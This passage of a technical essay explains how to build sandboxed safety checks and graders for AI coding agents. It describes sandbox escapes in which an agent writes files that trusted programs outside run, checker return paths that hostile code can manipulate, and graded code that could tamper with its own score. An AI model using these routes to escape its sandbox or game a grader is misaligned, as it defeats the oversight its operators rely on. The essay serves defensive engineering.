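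Before each measurement, the *guardscope* researchers tried an action that the control had to refuse, and continued only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. Operators could regularly run the same test through the real agent. This would have exposed the Windows problem, which the developer's manual test had missed.

### What comes back out of the sandbox

The checker has to read something from the sandbox, even if it is only one word. This return path is also a trust boundary, because hostile code in the sandbox can choose what to send, and the software that receives it usually has more rights than the sandbox.

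A check can print "allow" and then crash. Copilot blocks the action in this case, because it treats any error code from a command hook that runs before a tool call as a refusal. Claude Code by default accepts the printed answer unless the error code is 2. Copilot's rule is safer for a security check, since a program that crashed after printing its answer may not have finished checking. The safest return format is a fixed choice such as "allow" or "deny", with the checker rejecting everything else.

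Files are harder to handle because other programs may act on them. Over several months, Cohen and colleagues found seven ways around the restrictions in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the seven, the agent wrote a file in the project folder, where it was allowed to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox later treated the file as settings or as a program and ran what the agent had written. CodeRabbit had a similar problem when RuboCop loaded code from the project under review.

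Three of these four flaws were in Cursor, which has fixed them. The fourth was in Antigravity. Google accepted it and another Antigravity flaw as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would first need to trick a user or get them to trust a malicious project. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google patched neither. Needing a user's trust makes an attack harder, but developers often open other people's projects, and reading unfamiliar code is one of the main uses of a coding agent.

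Pillar sells software that monitors these handovers, so it has an interest in making them sound dangerous, but Cursor's fixes show that the problem was real. NVIDIA advises blocking an agent from writing outside its project folder, because computers automatically run some files outside it. This advice is sound but incomplete, because Pillar found that project folders can contain such files too.

A short safety check can avoid most of this. It doesn't need to leave files behind, so the checker can read the verdict and delete everything else along with the sandbox. If an operator keeps the check's written reasons, other software should treat them as untrusted text. This is especially important when the reasons are sent back to the watched agent, because hostile text could then reach the agent through its own checker.

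### Keeping the score separate from the graded code

A grader's score is unreliable if the code it judges can alter the scoring process. *guardscope* has a useful rule for preventing this, although the rule was written for testing controls, not for grading programs. Under this rule, no component under test may decide its own result. The control's log counts only as a claim, and a separate program works out the result by comparing the log with the kernel sensor's record. The tested software can't choose or change the sensor, or decide when measurement starts or stops. If a control reports that it blocked an action, *guardscope* counts the action as blocked only when the kernel record shows that it didn't happen.

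A grader can follow the same rule by running the model's program in a sandbox, copying out the answers as plain data, and comparing them with the correct answers in another process that the program can't change. The correct answers don't need to enter the sandbox. Lean's Comparator works similarly, building a proof in one place and checking the exported data in another.

Separating the tests from the program takes more work when the tests call the program's functions directly, because the two then usually run in the same process. An operator can put a small wrapper in the sandbox that receives one input at a time, passes it to the program and returns the output. Hostile code could take over the wrapper and send back any output, but the grader outside the sandbox would still compare each reply with the correct answer.
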